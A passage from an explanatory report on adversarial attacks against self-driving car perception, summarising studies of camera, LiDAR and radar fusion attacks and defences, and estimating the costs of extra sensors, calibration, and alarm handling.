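| Camera and LiDAR | None (random object) | 5.68% | 5.06% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 7.99% | 9.52% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 26.06% | 42.81% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 32.76% | 43.15% |

Adding a camera made the LiDAR attack much less effective, which fits the results of Wang and colleagues. But it also let the attacker target the camera image instead. On XENITH, the strongest attack hid 43.15% of cars from the fused detector, compared with 23.80% from the detector without a camera.

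The studies therefore disagree mostly because they compare different things. A second sensor helps if the attacker keeps attacking the first one, but if the attacker can choose which sensor to attack, fusion may be only as robust as the weaker sensor.

Adversarial training worked much better in this study. Tu and colleagues combined it with a step that removes noise from the image features. On XENITH, the share of attacks that hid a car or created a false one fell from 49.76% to 10.82%, and average precision on ordinary data fell by less than one percentage point. But the training was specific to this kind of rooftop object, and Tu and colleagues warn that it may not work against other attacks.

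The training also helped less with false cars than with hidden ones. Many of the false cars appeared far from the object on the roof. The detector combines the sensors by attaching part of the picture to each laser point, and a small error can attach it to a point far behind the correct one. LiDAR scans gradually while a camera captures its picture at once, so such errors also happen without an attack, and a consistency check between the two sensors has to tolerate them.

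#### A detector that relied mainly on LiDAR

A detector might seem safer if it relies mostly on the sensor that is harder to attack. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a detector that appeared to do this, favoring LiDAR over the camera. When given the LiDAR data from one scene and the picture from another, it still drew 91% of the boxes correctly according to the LiDAR data.

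Yet changing only the picture was enough to fool the detector. In 3,000 samples from KITTI, digital changes to the picture hid 94.17% of the detected vehicles and 97.11% of the pedestrians and cyclists, even though the LiDAR points were unchanged. A single patch designed to work on any vehicle succeeded in 64.03% of cases, while patches of random noise never did.

This is the clearest example of fusion failing while the evidence needed to raise an alarm is still available. A separate LiDAR detector might still have found most of these vehicles, and comparing its output with the fused detector's could then have revealed the missed detections. Park and colleagues suggest having the sensors validate one another before the final detection, but they did not test this.

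When the researchers tried to create false objects, the system applied a very simple consistency rule and ignored any area of the scene without LiDAR points. The attack still succeeded in 89.1% of attempts for vehicles. Checking only that LiDAR has recorded something in the right place is evidently too weak, because a road scene contains many laser points that belong to other things.

Park and colleagues also tried several ways to make the fused detector more robust. Adversarial training worked best against attacks that hide vehicles, reducing their success rate from 94% to 63%. A different way of combining the sensors worked better against attacks that create false objects, reducing their success rate from 89% to 39%, but 80% of the attacks on real vehicles still succeeded. Both methods made the detector less accurate on ordinary data.

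#### One object that both sensors miss

In all these studies, at least some of the LiDAR evidence remained usable. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined a harder case, in which neither the camera detector nor the LiDAR detector recognises a slightly misshapen object on the road. An object's shape affects both its camera image and its laser echoes, so an attacker can target both sensors with a single object.

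The tests used detectors from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. An attack succeeded only if both sensors' detectors missed the object. In 100 real driving scenes with a simulated altered object added, the success rate was 100% for a traffic cone and a bench, and between 91% and 97% for a toy car. The detectors recognised the normal versions of these objects in every scene. In a driving simulator, an Apollo car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone every time.

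The physical tests were smaller. With a real LiDAR sensor on a vehicle, the detector missed an altered cube in 107 of 108 frames, but found an ordinary cube of the same size in 84 of 99 frames. The researchers then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested the camera and LiDAR together on a miniature road. The camera and LiDAR detectors both missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, or 17 of 20 with a LiDAR detector that the cone was not designed to evade. The researchers did not test a complete automated car on a real road.

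Comparing the two lists of detected objects would not reveal this attack, because the object is missing from both. Comparing measured depths would probably miss it too, for the same reason that it misses a sticker on a sign. But the laser pulses still bounce off the object, so a system that brakes for any solid shape in its lane, even one it doesn't recognise, might stop in time. Such a system would also brake more often for harmless objects.

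Smoothing the input data was the most effective defence that Cao and colleagues tried, and it lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 66%. They expect that more cameras and LiDAR sensors at different positions, or radar, would make the attack harder, but they did not test this. Radar might not solve the problem, because an object's shape affects radar echoes too.

Misleading words on a sign cause the same problem for driving models that can read. Every camera captures the same words, so comparing the cameras' images reveals no inconsistency.

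### Camera and radar

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published the newest broad test of fusion, which covers five camera–radar systems. Two of the systems detect objects, and three estimate the distance to every part of the picture. The researchers used recordings from nuScenes, a large collection of real driving data. They altered the camera data in eight ways (seven kinds of blur and one lens distortion) and the radar data in three (making distances wrong, adding ghost points and removing real points). Each test attacked only one sensor.

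The table shows the change in mean average precision for the first two systems (a decrease is bad) and in average depth error for the other three (an increase is bad). The camera columns show one kind of blur, which imitates vertical shaking, at its weakest and strongest settings. The radar columns show the strongest settings for wrong distances (an error of 200%) and missing points (70% removed).

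| System | Camera, weak blur | Camera, strong blur | Radar, wrong distances | Radar, missing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (objects) | −20% | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN (objects) | −14% | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA (depth) | +48% | +175% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave (depth) | +251% | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN (depth) | +104% | +333% | +17% | +2% |

The study lists RC-PDA twice in the camera tests, and the table uses the entry with the lower initial error. Each percentage compares a result with the same system's performance on unaltered data in the same test.

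Blurring the picture did far more damage than corrupting the radar data, and all five systems suffered more from the camera attacks. The amount of damage varied greatly between systems. Even the weakest vertical blur increased Cam&mmWave's error by 251%, the figure Zhou and colleagues highlight. The same blur increased RC-PDA's error by 48%.

The likely reason is that these systems rely mostly on the camera. A picture has a value for every pixel, while radar provides only scattered points, so the networks learn to use radar mainly as a supplement. This also explains why the radar attacks had so little effect. Their small effect doesn't show that radar itself is hard to attack.

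The result might differ for an attacker who designs false radar data against a particular system. Zhou and colleagues applied fixed changes of increasing strength and did not optimise them. It is also hard to tell when a blurred picture and a wrong radar distance are equally strong attacks.

#### Fusion can discard the evidence

Object detectors of this type commonly first look for objects in the camera image, then keep only the radar points that match one. This filtering protects the output from ghost points. But if an attack hides a car from the camera, the system may also discard the car's radar points. A consistency check to detect such attacks would therefore need the radar data from before the filtering.

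Zhou and colleagues propose a check of this kind without testing it. One version compares the two sensors' distances for the same place and divides the difference by their combined uncertainty:

disagreement = |camera distance − radar distance| / (camera uncertainty + radar uncertainty)

If the camera gives 40 metres with an uncertainty of 4, and the radar gives 20 metres with an uncertainty of 1, the disagreement is (40 − 20) / (4 + 1) = 4. If the camera gives 22 metres instead, the disagreement is (22 − 20) / (4 + 1) = 0.4. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

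Dividing by the uncertainty prevents many false alarms, but it could also hide an attack. Suppose heavy blur raises the camera's uncertainty from 4 to 19 metres. The same 20-metre gap then gives a disagreement of only 20 / 20 = 1. The system would therefore have to treat the high uncertainty itself as a warning. Under the proposal, it would gradually give less weight to a sensor that seems unreliable, and in severe cases it could switch to the other sensor.

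Switching to radar works only if the car can drive on radar alone, at least long enough to stop. The five systems were built around the camera, so they may not have a usable radar-only mode. Zhou and colleagues recommend that future tests include attacks that were not used to train the defence, and measure whether the system stops relying on the correct sensor.

### When two sensors agree on something false

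An attacker could also create a false object in two sensors rather than hide a real one. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, published in April 2026, Khan and Hasan simulated this attack on a camera and LiDAR. They added a picture of a car or pedestrian to recorded KITTI scenes, with matching laser points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector found 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, so the attack succeeded in 85.5% of the 400 scenes. The detector's confidence in these detections averaged 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians.

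The simulation changed the recorded data directly, so it did not test whether any equipment can produce the right camera image and the right LiDAR points at the same moment. On a road, the attacker would have to know how the car's sensors are positioned relative to each other and keep both false signals aligned while the car moves. The LiDAR sensor used for KITTI completes a rotation in about a tenth of a second, so the signals would also have to arrive within roughly that time. Sunlight could weaken the projected image.

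#### Did the detector use the camera?

The 85.5% figure is evidence against fusion only if the detector used both sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* describes a system that attaches information from the picture to each laser point and passes the result to the PointPillars detector. But the standard PointPillars takes only laser points, and Cao and colleagues list it among LiDAR-based designs. Khan and Hasan used a pre-trained version and do not show that the picture affected its decisions.

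Two control tests could have settled this, one adding only the false laser points and the other adding only the false picture. If about 85% of the false objects still appeared with the laser points alone, the false picture would have contributed nothing. The study reports neither test, so the result may only show that a LiDAR detector recognises realistic laser points as a car. The false objects came from real KITTI scenes, which would make them easy to recognise.

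The study did not test a consistency check either. Its argument that matching false evidence could pass one is still sound, because a check that looks only for disagreement would find none if the false data agreed in position, size and time. But a real attacker would have to make the data agree using roadside equipment, and each additional kind of measurement would make this harder, since radar, for instance, might detect no object there.

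### What an attacker has to do as sensors are added

The tests suggest that extra sensors add much less work for an attacker who only wants to spoil the fused output than for one who also wants to keep the sensors from disagreeing.

| Sensors | What may be enough to spoil the output | What an attack needs to avoid a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | Fooling that camera | Nothing more, since there is no second sensor |
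| Several cameras | Fooling one or more, depending on how the system combines them | Fooling all of them in the same way, from different angles |
| Stereo pair | A repeating pattern, or damage to one lens | A pattern that both cameras capture |
| Camera and radar | Blurring the picture | False or missing radar data that match the picture |
| Camera and LiDAR | Altering only the picture | An object that both detectors miss, or matching false data in both |

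The right-hand column assumes that the car compares its sensors and that the comparison is strict enough. A loose check may allow attacks on a single sensor, as Park and colleagues showed with a check that accepted any area containing laser points. A strict check will raise more false alarms when sensors are misaligned or one is dirty.

Whether one attack can affect every sensor matters more than how many sensors there are. Three cameras can capture the same patch, and a single misshapen cone can go undetected by both a camera and a LiDAR detector. Attacking the two sensors separately takes more equipment and precise timing, so Cao and colleagues looked for a single object that would fool both.

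#### How close the tests came to real vehicles

Only some of these studies used real sensors, and most gave the attacker detailed knowledge of the system.

| Study | Most realistic test | What the attacker knew or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Real vehicle and commercial stereo cameras | Could show a simple pattern on an obstacle |
| Cao and colleagues | Real LiDAR on a vehicle; camera and LiDAR together only in miniature | Knew the detectors in full |
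| *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* | Commercial stereo camera and an unchanging scene | Could touch the camera |
| Răduţoiu and colleagues | Three webcams and a screen in a laboratory | Knew the detector in full |
| Tu and colleagues | Driving recordings with a simulated object | Knew the detector in full |
| Park and colleagues | Driving recordings with altered pictures | Knew the detector in full |
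| Wang and colleagues | Driving recordings with altered pictures or LiDAR data | Knew the detector in full in most tests |
| Zhou and colleagues | Driving recordings with altered pictures or radar data | Did not know the detector's parameters |
| *Cross-Modal Phantom* | Driving recordings with altered pictures and LiDAR data | Knew roughly how the sensors were positioned, but not the detector's parameters |

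The stereo results are the closest to real driving, because the equipment was commercially available and the attack made driving software brake. The studies that edited recordings can show that a network is vulnerable, but not that someone could produce the same data from the roadside.

Some of these attacks would be much weaker if the attacker knew less about the target system. Tu and colleagues designed rooftop objects using one of two collections of recordings. The overall success rate was 35% to 50% against a detector trained on the same collection, but only 17% to 18% against one trained on the other. Cao and colleagues' objects transferred better, with an average success rate of about 75% against combinations of detectors they weren't designed for. But several of those combinations shared a camera or LiDAR detector with the one used to design the object, so the attacker already had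 part of the target system.

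## What do the extra sensors cost?

At current mass-market prices, the cameras, radars and LiDARs on a robotaxi cost roughly $1,200 more than the cameras on a camera-only car. Ten years ago, one LiDAR could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The sensors also have to be kept aligned, clean and synchronised, and the car's software has to handle disagreements between them. This work can cost more than the sensors themselves.

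### What carmakers pay for a sensor

Sensor makers rarely publish prices, but dividing their revenue by units sold gives an average. Hesai's *Inside Information Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports product revenue of RMB859.7 million and shipments of 628,275 LiDARs. That works out to about RMB1,370 ($202) per LiDAR, a slight overestimate because the revenue includes some robot parts. The same calculation for a year earlier gives about RMB1,990, so the average fell by almost a third.

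RoboSense, Hesai's main Chinese rival, charges similar prices. The figures in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) work out to about RMB1,330 per LiDAR, roughly half the average a year earlier. Part of that drop may come from selling far more sensors for robots, which could be cheaper models. RoboSense's prices may not stay this low, because it lost RMB160 million in those six months while its material costs rose. Hesai, though, made a profit at similar prices.

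LiDARs made outside China cost much more. According to CMC Markets' *Lidar Sector Roundup* (2026), the US maker Ouster had revenue of $55 million in the second quarter of 2026 and shipped 17,000 sensors, an average of about $3,200 per sensor. Only about 53% of those sensors were LiDARs, and Ouster sells mostly to industry and infrastructure operators, so this average doesn't show what a LiDAR for an ordinary car would cost. Still, US carmakers have few cheap alternatives to Chinese suppliers. RJ Scaringe, chief executive of the electric-car maker Rivian, told Reuters that all the real choices in the "low hundreds of dollars" come from China (Quartz, 2026). US lawmakers are examining those suppliers over national security concerns, and Rivian is considering making LiDARs in the United States with Chinese technology.

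Cameras are far cheaper. *Yole sees automotive camera module market approaching $9BN by 2030* (2025) puts the 2024 market for car camera modules at around $6 billion, and the research firm Yole Group counts more than 250 million modules shipped that year. The average is therefore about $24 per module, across everything from simple reversing cameras to high-resolution ones.

Radar prices are harder to find. Microwave Journal reports a forecast that a standard car radar could cost as little as $30 by 2030. The more detailed "imaging" radars cost more. The comparison below assumes $50 per radar.

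### Sensor counts and the reasons for them

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars, according to Waymo (2024). The previous generation had 29 cameras, 5 LiDARs and the same number of radars, 9to5Google reported.

Waymo (2026) gives rare events, darkness and bad weather as its reasons for using LiDAR and radar alongside cameras, and does not mention deliberate attacks. It explains that LiDAR supplies its own light and measures distance to within centimetres, and that radar keeps working in rain and snow. If something limits a camera's view, LiDAR and radar can take over.

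By contrast, Tesla's Cybercab has eight cameras and no LiDAR or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the choice in August 2025 on grounds of safety rather than cost. He asked, according to Teslarati, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He called this "sensor contention" and wrote that Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to make them safer, but he gave no figures in the post. Musk also claimed that contention was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, but Electrek (2025) pointed out that Waymo was already testing driverless cars on freeways in three cities.

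Rivian is adding more kinds of sensor. The Drive lists 10 external cameras, 5 radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors on its cars, and future versions of its R2 model will add LiDAR. Vidya Rajagopalan, who leads Rivian's electrical hardware, told an audience that the car relies mostly on cameras but that radar and LiDAR are critical for unusual cases. At the same event, according to InsideEVs, she put the price of a good LiDAR at several hundred dollars. Fortune (2025) reports that Rivian decided to add LiDAR because its cost, performance and design had improved.

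### What a fleet would pay

The following comparison uses sensor counts from these three companies but the same average prices for all of them. It assumes:

- $24 per camera, from Yole's figures
- $50 per radar, an assumption
- $200 per LiDAR, from the Chinese makers' accounts
- one LiDAR on the Rivian-type car
- no ultrasonic sensors, microphones, wiring, computers or installation

| Sensor set | Cameras | Radars | LiDARs | Cost per car | Cost for 100,000 cars |
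|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Tesla's Cybercab | 8 | 0 | 0 | $192 | $19.2 million |
| Like Rivian's, with LiDAR | 10 | 5 | 1 | $690 | $69.0 million |
| Like Waymo's sixth generation | 13 | 6 | 4 | $1,412 | $141.2 million |

The Waymo-type set costs $1,220 more per car than the camera-only set, or $122 million more for the fleet. LiDAR accounts for two thirds of that difference. At Ouster's average of $3,200 per LiDAR sensor, the Waymo-type set would cost about $13,400 per car, or $1.34 billion for the fleet. Doubling the assumed radar price would add only $300 per car.

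These are not the companies' actual costs. Waymo designs its own LiDAR and chips, and spreads the cost of that work over far fewer vehicles than a mass-market supplier does. Chulong Chen, an engineer at the robotaxi developer Motional, wrote in 2024 that LiDAR was still one of the most expensive parts of a driverless car's hardware (Chen's *Technically Speaking* presents radar as a possible alternative). For Waymo's cameras, the average may be closer to the actual cost, because the company says its 17-megapixel camera costs about the same as a traditional automotive one.

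*Вже не преміум-фіча* (ITC.ua, 2026) reports that BYD, a Chinese carmaker, will charge customers 9,900 yuan ($1,435) for a driver-assistance package with LiDAR on mass-market models. That is about seven times the average price of the LiDAR alone, but it also covers the computer and software.

A consistency check can use fewer sensors than the full robotaxi set. At the same assumed prices, a second forward camera adds $24 per car, a radar $50 and a LiDAR $200. The detector by Zhang and colleagues that could identify the attacked sensor used three cameras and a LiDAR. To use it, a car with only one forward camera would need two more cameras and a LiDAR, at a cost of $248 per car, or $24.8 million for 100,000 cars.

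### Keeping the sensors aligned

A check that compares sensors relies on knowing exactly where each one points. Suppose a minor collision turns a camera by half a degree, and the software doesn't notice. A LiDAR echo from 50 metres away then lands in the wrong place in the picture by

50 × tan(0.5°) ≈ 0.44 metres

The error is 0.22 metres at a distance of 25 metres and 0.87 metres at 100 metres. In the image from a camera with the 1,000-pixel focal length used in the stereo example, the error is about 8.7 pixels at every distance. A pedestrian half a metre wide covers only 10 pixels at 50 metres, so the echo could easily land beside the pedestrian it came from.

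A stereo camera is even more sensitive to small rotations. If one of its two cameras turns sideways by half a degree, every disparity changes by about 8.7 pixels. An object 25 metres away, with a correct disparity of 20 pixels, would then appear to be about 17 or 44 metres away, depending on which way the camera turned. Zhang and colleagues allowed a difference of only 3 pixels for most distances, and a turn of 0.17 degrees would produce a difference that large.

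Workshops can recalibrate sensors after a collision or a new windscreen. In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cars, if one car in five needed this each year at a cost of $200, the fleet would pay $4 million a year. After five years, calibration would have cost as much as buying one LiDAR for every car.

### Keeping the sensors in time

Sensors also have to measure the same moment. If two cars approach each other at 15 metres per second each, their relative speed is 30 metres per second. If one car's LiDAR takes its measurement 50 milliseconds after the camera, the other car has come closer by

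30 × 0.05 = 1.5 metres

Software can correct for much of this if the delay is known. It can calculate how far the car moved in 50 milliseconds, but it has to estimate how other vehicles moved. A shared clock that timestamps every measurement to within a millisecond would reduce the timing error to 3 centimetres. The sensors and computer network would have to support such a clock, and the LiDAR's gradual scan complicates the timing.

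### What an attacker can hide within the tolerance

A check that raised an alarm at every difference of 0.44 or 1.5 metres would go off constantly on a car with these errors. Its tolerances have to be wider than the errors, so the check also misses attacks that move an object by less than the tolerance.

How much a position error matters depends on its direction. False LiDAR data that make a car 50 metres away appear 1.4 metres closer would hardly change what the driving software should do, but a sideways shift of 0.4 metres could matter. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres free on each side, and the shift would seem to use up almost half of that. Making a truck disappear is much harder to hide, because a tolerance of a metre or two can't explain a missing truck.

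Averaging several frames can reduce random errors, which allows a narrower tolerance, but it doesn't reduce a constant misalignment. Software can recognise and correct the misalignment of a turned camera because everything in the picture shifts in the same direction. If only one car is out of place, misalignment is a poor explanation. An attacker might try to exploit this correction by shifting the whole picture slightly, so that the software adjusts to the attack as if the camera were misaligned.

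Better calibration and timing therefore not only prevent false alarms but also shrink the range of attacks that can pass, so a security check may need more precise alignment than driving alone does.

### Cleaning, repair and power

A dirty lens can make two sensors disagree, just as an attack can. Partly for this reason, Waymo's cars have built-in cleaning systems. The company notes that raindrops, grime and ice can interfere with ordinary car cameras. Every cleaned sensor needs parts such as nozzles or wipers, which can also fail.

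More sensors also mean more repairs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of sensors fail each year and each repair costs $300 including labour. A fleet of 100,000 camera-only cars with eight sensors each would need 8,000 repairs a year, for $2.4 million. The same size fleet with Waymo's 23 cameras, LiDARs and radars on each car would need 23,000, for $6.9 million. The chance that a given car has at least one failure in a year rises from about 8% to 21%. But a car with more kinds of sensor may be able to finish its journey when one fails.

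Extra sensors use little of a car's energy. If each LiDAR uses 15 watts, four of them use 0.6 kilowatt-hours in ten hours of driving. An electric car that uses 18 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres would lose a little over 3 kilometres of range. The computer that processes the data also needs power, and how much depends heavily on the software.

Some consistency checks run very quickly, and AD² takes less than a millisecond per example. PhyScout is slower, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 2 metres before PhyScout detects an attack. The check is only part of the added computing, because the car's computer also has to process the extra sensor's data for driving.

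### Storing data and replacing a sensor

Cameras produce most of the data. If each of Waymo's 13 cameras records 17 million pixels 20 times a second, at one byte per pixel, together they produce 4.4 gigabytes a second, or about 16 terabytes an hour, before compression. A LiDAR that records a million points a second at 16 bytes per point produces only 0.016 gigabytes a second, so four of them add less than 2%. On a car with many high-resolution cameras, adding another camera of the same kind therefore increases storage much more than adding a LiDAR.

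A fleet operator would not keep all of this, but investigating an alarm requires the data from just before and after it. Ten seconds of data from all 13 cameras comes to 44 gigabytes before compression.

Replacing a sensor creates more work. Waymo replaced its 29 cameras with 13 that have a different resolution and arrangement on the vehicle. A detector trained on images from the old cameras may flag unaltered images from the new ones as anomalies. The old detector in the GraphRectify tests had a similar problem when only the classifier changed.

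How much work retraining takes depends on the kind of detector. One that learns only from natural data needs new recordings but no labelled attacks. A detector like AD² also needs examples of attacks on the new cameras, either simulated or produced physically. Ordinary object detectors need images in which people have marked the objects, although a LiDAR can supply distances automatically.

Both kinds need new thresholds and new tests of their false-alarm rates. As explained earlier, supporting a claim of one false alarm per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 alarm-free hours. A company with 1,000 test cars could record 3,000 hours in a day, while a small manufacturer with three cars driving eight hours a day would need about four months. Changing a sensor is therefore much more expensive for a small manufacturer.

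### The cost of acting on an alarm

When sensors disagree, the car can slow down, stop or hand over control. Each response is useful during a real attack but has drawbacks if the disagreement is a false alarm.

Slowing down is the mildest response. Under hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs 56 metres to stop from 30 metres per second but 25 metres from 20, so slowing to 20 helps if a hidden obstacle turns out to be real. It also gives the detector time to examine more frames, but it delays the car or annoys the drivers behind.

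An emergency stop can itself cause a crash. Suppose another car follows 30 metres behind at the same speed, 30 metres per second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. That driver covers 45 metres before starting to brake. If both cars brake equally hard, the second hits the first. Stopping gently at the roadside is safer, but the car needs reliable sensors to get there.

A third response is to switch to a backup controller, a simpler driving system that only has to keep the car in its lane and bring it to a safe stop. The backup should use different sensors from the main system, since an attack on a shared camera could affect both. On a car with radar and LiDAR, the backup could ignore the camera, at least for a short distance. A camera-only car could at best use its remaining cameras, and darkness or fog may affect all of them. The backup also needs its own software and tests, and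 possibly its own computer.

Handing control to a person avoids much of that, but the person needs time to understand the situation, and at motorway speed the car travels 150 metres in five seconds. A robotaxi has no driver, so it would have to contact a remote operator and stay safe in the meantime.

#### When is a response worth it?

The answer depends on how many alarms are real. Let p be that share, L the loss that a response prevents if the attack is real, and c the cost of responding to a false alarm. A response is worthwhile on average if

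pL > (1 − p)c

If responding to a real attack prevents a loss of $1 million, and one alarm in 10,000 is real, then responding prevents an average loss of $100 per alarm. Slowing down is worthwhile if it costs $1 in delay, but an emergency stop is not if it costs $1,000 in delay and crash risk. If only one alarm in 10 million is real, the average benefit falls to 10 cents, so even slowing down is not worthwhile.

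Nobody knows how common real attacks on cars will be, so an operator can't choose these values precisely. The formula still supports a graded response, in which the car reacts mildly to weak evidence and stops completely only when the evidence is strong.

Reviewing alarms costs money too. Suppose 100,000 cars drive ten hours a day, each raises one false alarm an hour, and a person spends a minute on each alarm. Reviewing the million alarms a day would take about 2,100 full-time workers. At $20 an hour, their wages would be about $122 million a year, as much as all the extra hardware in the comparison above. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the same work would take about 17 hours a day and cost $122,000 a year.

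#### Alarms that an attacker wants

An attacker who only wants to halt a car has an easier task than one who wants to fool it. Halting it only requires making two sensors disagree, for example by shining a bright light into one camera or smearing mud on its lens. Chen and colleagues raised the same objection to detectors that reject even slightly altered inputs.

Each extra sensor gives an attacker another target. A pattern on a wall that disrupts one car's stereo camera could also stop every passing car of the same model. If the cars stop in their lanes, one cheap pattern could block the road.

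The best protection is a response that does little harm. An attacker gains much less from a car that slows slightly and continues with its other sensors than from one that stops. To respond this way, the car must work out which sensor to ignore. The detector by Zhang and colleagues did so in about 98% of tests with one attacked sensor, but it needed the extra cameras. Spending more on sensors can thus reduce the harm alarms cause, if the added sensors help identify the faulty one.

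This is also the strongest part of Musk's argument. If a car's one camera and one radar disagree, there is often no way to tell which is right, and a bad rule for choosing could make the car less safe. But removing the radar leaves the camera's mistakes in place and removes the disagreements that would have revealed some of them. Whether a camera-only car is safer overall depends on how well the car with more sensors handles disagreements, and Musk's post includes no measurements of that.

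### Don't cars have these sensors already?

The prices above may overstate the cost of a consistency check, since many carmakers buy the extra sensors for other reasons. Waymo and Rivian want them for darkness, weather and unusual situations. A consistency check on such a car needs no new sensors, and its cost is mostly software.

Suppose developing and testing the software costs $10 million. That is $100 per car for a fleet of 100,000, or $10 per car for a fleet of a million, which is less than half the cost of a single camera.

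The number of cars that could benefit depends on the sensor. New passenger cars in China had an average of 5.2 cameras in 2025, according to *Automotive Vision Industry Report, 2025* (2025). Worldwide, IDTechEx's *Automotive Radar Market 2025-2045* estimates that there were 1.53 radars per car in 2024. LiDAR is less common but spreading fast. Carmakers installed 3.21 million LiDARs in Chinese passenger cars in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, and 18.5% of new ones had LiDAR in December, according to *China and Global LiDAR Application Research Report 2025-2026* (2026). From 2028, a new Chinese standard will set stricter requirements for automatic emergency braking, especially at night. The LiDAR report predicts that this will make LiDAR indispensable, but the requirements are for braking, and carmakers might meet them another way.

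A car with several cameras can't always compare them, because they must capture the same area and many point in different directions. Surround-view cameras, which mainly help with parking, made up 43% of car cameras fitted in China in the first nine months of 2025. About 1.2 million sets had three forward cameras, or roughly 7% of new cars if the figures cover the same months. Using fewer cameras to save money can also reduce the overlap. Waymo has kept overlapping views with fewer cameras, and its short-range LiDARs already match distances to parts of the picture, the main step in a camera–LiDAR check.

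The sensors' raw data may also be unavailable. If a supplier's radar sends the main computer only a list of detected vehicles, or the fusion software discards radar points that don't match the picture, a check added later has little data to compare. Changing this in an existing car could require new electronics rather than a software update.

On balance, the argument is convincing for robotaxis and well-equipped cars, where buying sensors only for security would make little sense anyway. It is much weaker for camera-only cars. Even where the sensors add no cost, the manufacturer still has to pay for tighter calibration, more testing and responding to alarms.

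### Drones, fixed cameras and phones

A small drone might use 150 watts to stay in the air, so a LiDAR that adds 15 watts would shorten a 30-minute flight to about 27 minutes, before counting the energy needed to lift the sensor. Some larger drones carry LiDAR, but a second camera is much more practical for a small one. The two cameras have to be close together, however. If they are 10 centimetres apart and have the same focal length as before, an object 25 metres away has a disparity of only 4 pixels, compared with 20 on the car.

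Fixed cameras run on mains power and don't have to be carried. Because they don't move, a technician can align them once and the background stays mostly the same. If neighbouring cameras in a station or car park already have overlapping views, comparing those views requires only software and a common clock. Price is the main obstacle to adding LiDAR. At Ouster's average price, fitting one sensor beside each of 20 cameras would cost about $64,000 before installation, although a site that can use the cheaper Chinese sensors would pay far less.

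A phone has little room, but many models already have two or three cameras on the back. With two cameras 2 centimetres apart, an object half a metre away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and one 10 centimetres farther has about 33. That difference is enough to distinguish a flat photograph from a real object at arm's length. At 25 metres the disparity is less than one pixel, so the second camera adds almost no depth information.

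Even these cameras help only if the software receives both pictures. A website that accepts uploaded photographs usually gets a single image, so it can't check that image against another sensor, however much it spends.

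## Can one camera do the same job?

A sticker that makes a classifier misread a road sign can pass the sensor comparisons described so far, because all the sensors detect a sign. Some single-camera checks can catch it by comparing different conclusions from the same pictures, such as what an object is and how it moves, and raising an alarm if they conflict. These checks need extra computation but no new hardware.

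### Does the object move as its label implies?

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a detector that checks whether an object's label matches its movement. Driving software usually draws a box around each object and follows it from frame to frame. PercepGuard uses a small neural network to predict what the object is, such as a car or a pedestrian, from only the box's position, height and width in each frame. It raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the object detector's label.

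Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead. With the 1,000-pixel focal length from the earlier examples, a 1.7-metre pedestrian is 57 pixels tall in the picture, and 113 pixels tall a second later. Suppose instead that the car is following a van at the same speed, and a pattern on the van makes the detector label it "person". The van's box stays the same size, so a real pedestrian in its place would have to be moving at 15 metres per second.

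PercepGuard needs about five frames, which is 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the recordings in the main test ran at only five frames a second, so five frames covered almost a second of movement. Cars and pedestrians would probably be harder to tell apart over 0.17 seconds.

The network wrongly flagged about 5% of unaltered objects, so a street with 20 objects would produce one false alarm on average. The table shows how often PercepGuard caught attacks that made the object detector label a car as a person.

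| Altered area, in a picture of 416 × 416 pixels | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 pixels | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 40 × 40 pixels | 100% | 90.3% |
| 60 × 60 pixels | 100% | 85.7% |
| More than half the picture | not reported | 42.4% |

With a larger area, an informed attacker can change the shape of the box as well as the label, for instance by making a car's wide box tall and narrow.

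A box that stays the same size could also be a real pedestrian in front of a parked car. Man and colleagues therefore gave the network two more inputs, the car's speed and the object's velocity relative to the car. In a simulator, this version caught 99.4% of informed attacks that altered only the camera picture. The improvement over 85.7% may partly reflect the different data. The false-alarm rate was also higher in the simulator, at about 8%.

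Relative velocity comes from LiDAR or radar, but it contributed little. The detection rate was still 97.9% when the attacker could also falsify the LiDAR data, compared with 85.3% when the attacker could falsify the car's own speed. The car's own speed was therefore the more useful input, and it requires no new sensor because every car already measures it.

The version that uses the car's speed also caught 43 of 45 attacks in a car park and on a campus street, where a monitor or projector displayed images on the back of a truck. Both misses were at 2 miles an hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

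PercepGuard can't find a hidden object, because there is no box to follow. It also can't help when the false label implies the same movement as the true one. For example, a stop sign mislabeled as a speed-limit sign grows in the picture just as a speed-limit sign would.

#### Voting over several pictures of a sign

A check of the sign's appearance could catch that error. In *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) change the brightness of each picture and measure how far the classifier's probabilities move, which is similar to feature squeezing. Their detector flags the sign if most of the recent pictures look suspicious.

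Voting helps only if the check on each picture is right more than half the time. If errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 pictures raises 70% accuracy to 92%, but lowers 40% accuracy to 25%. Successive pictures of one sign are not independent, so the real benefit is smaller. The method also assumes that the software tracks the sign perfectly. The test stickers came from an existing attack that was not designed to evade the detector.

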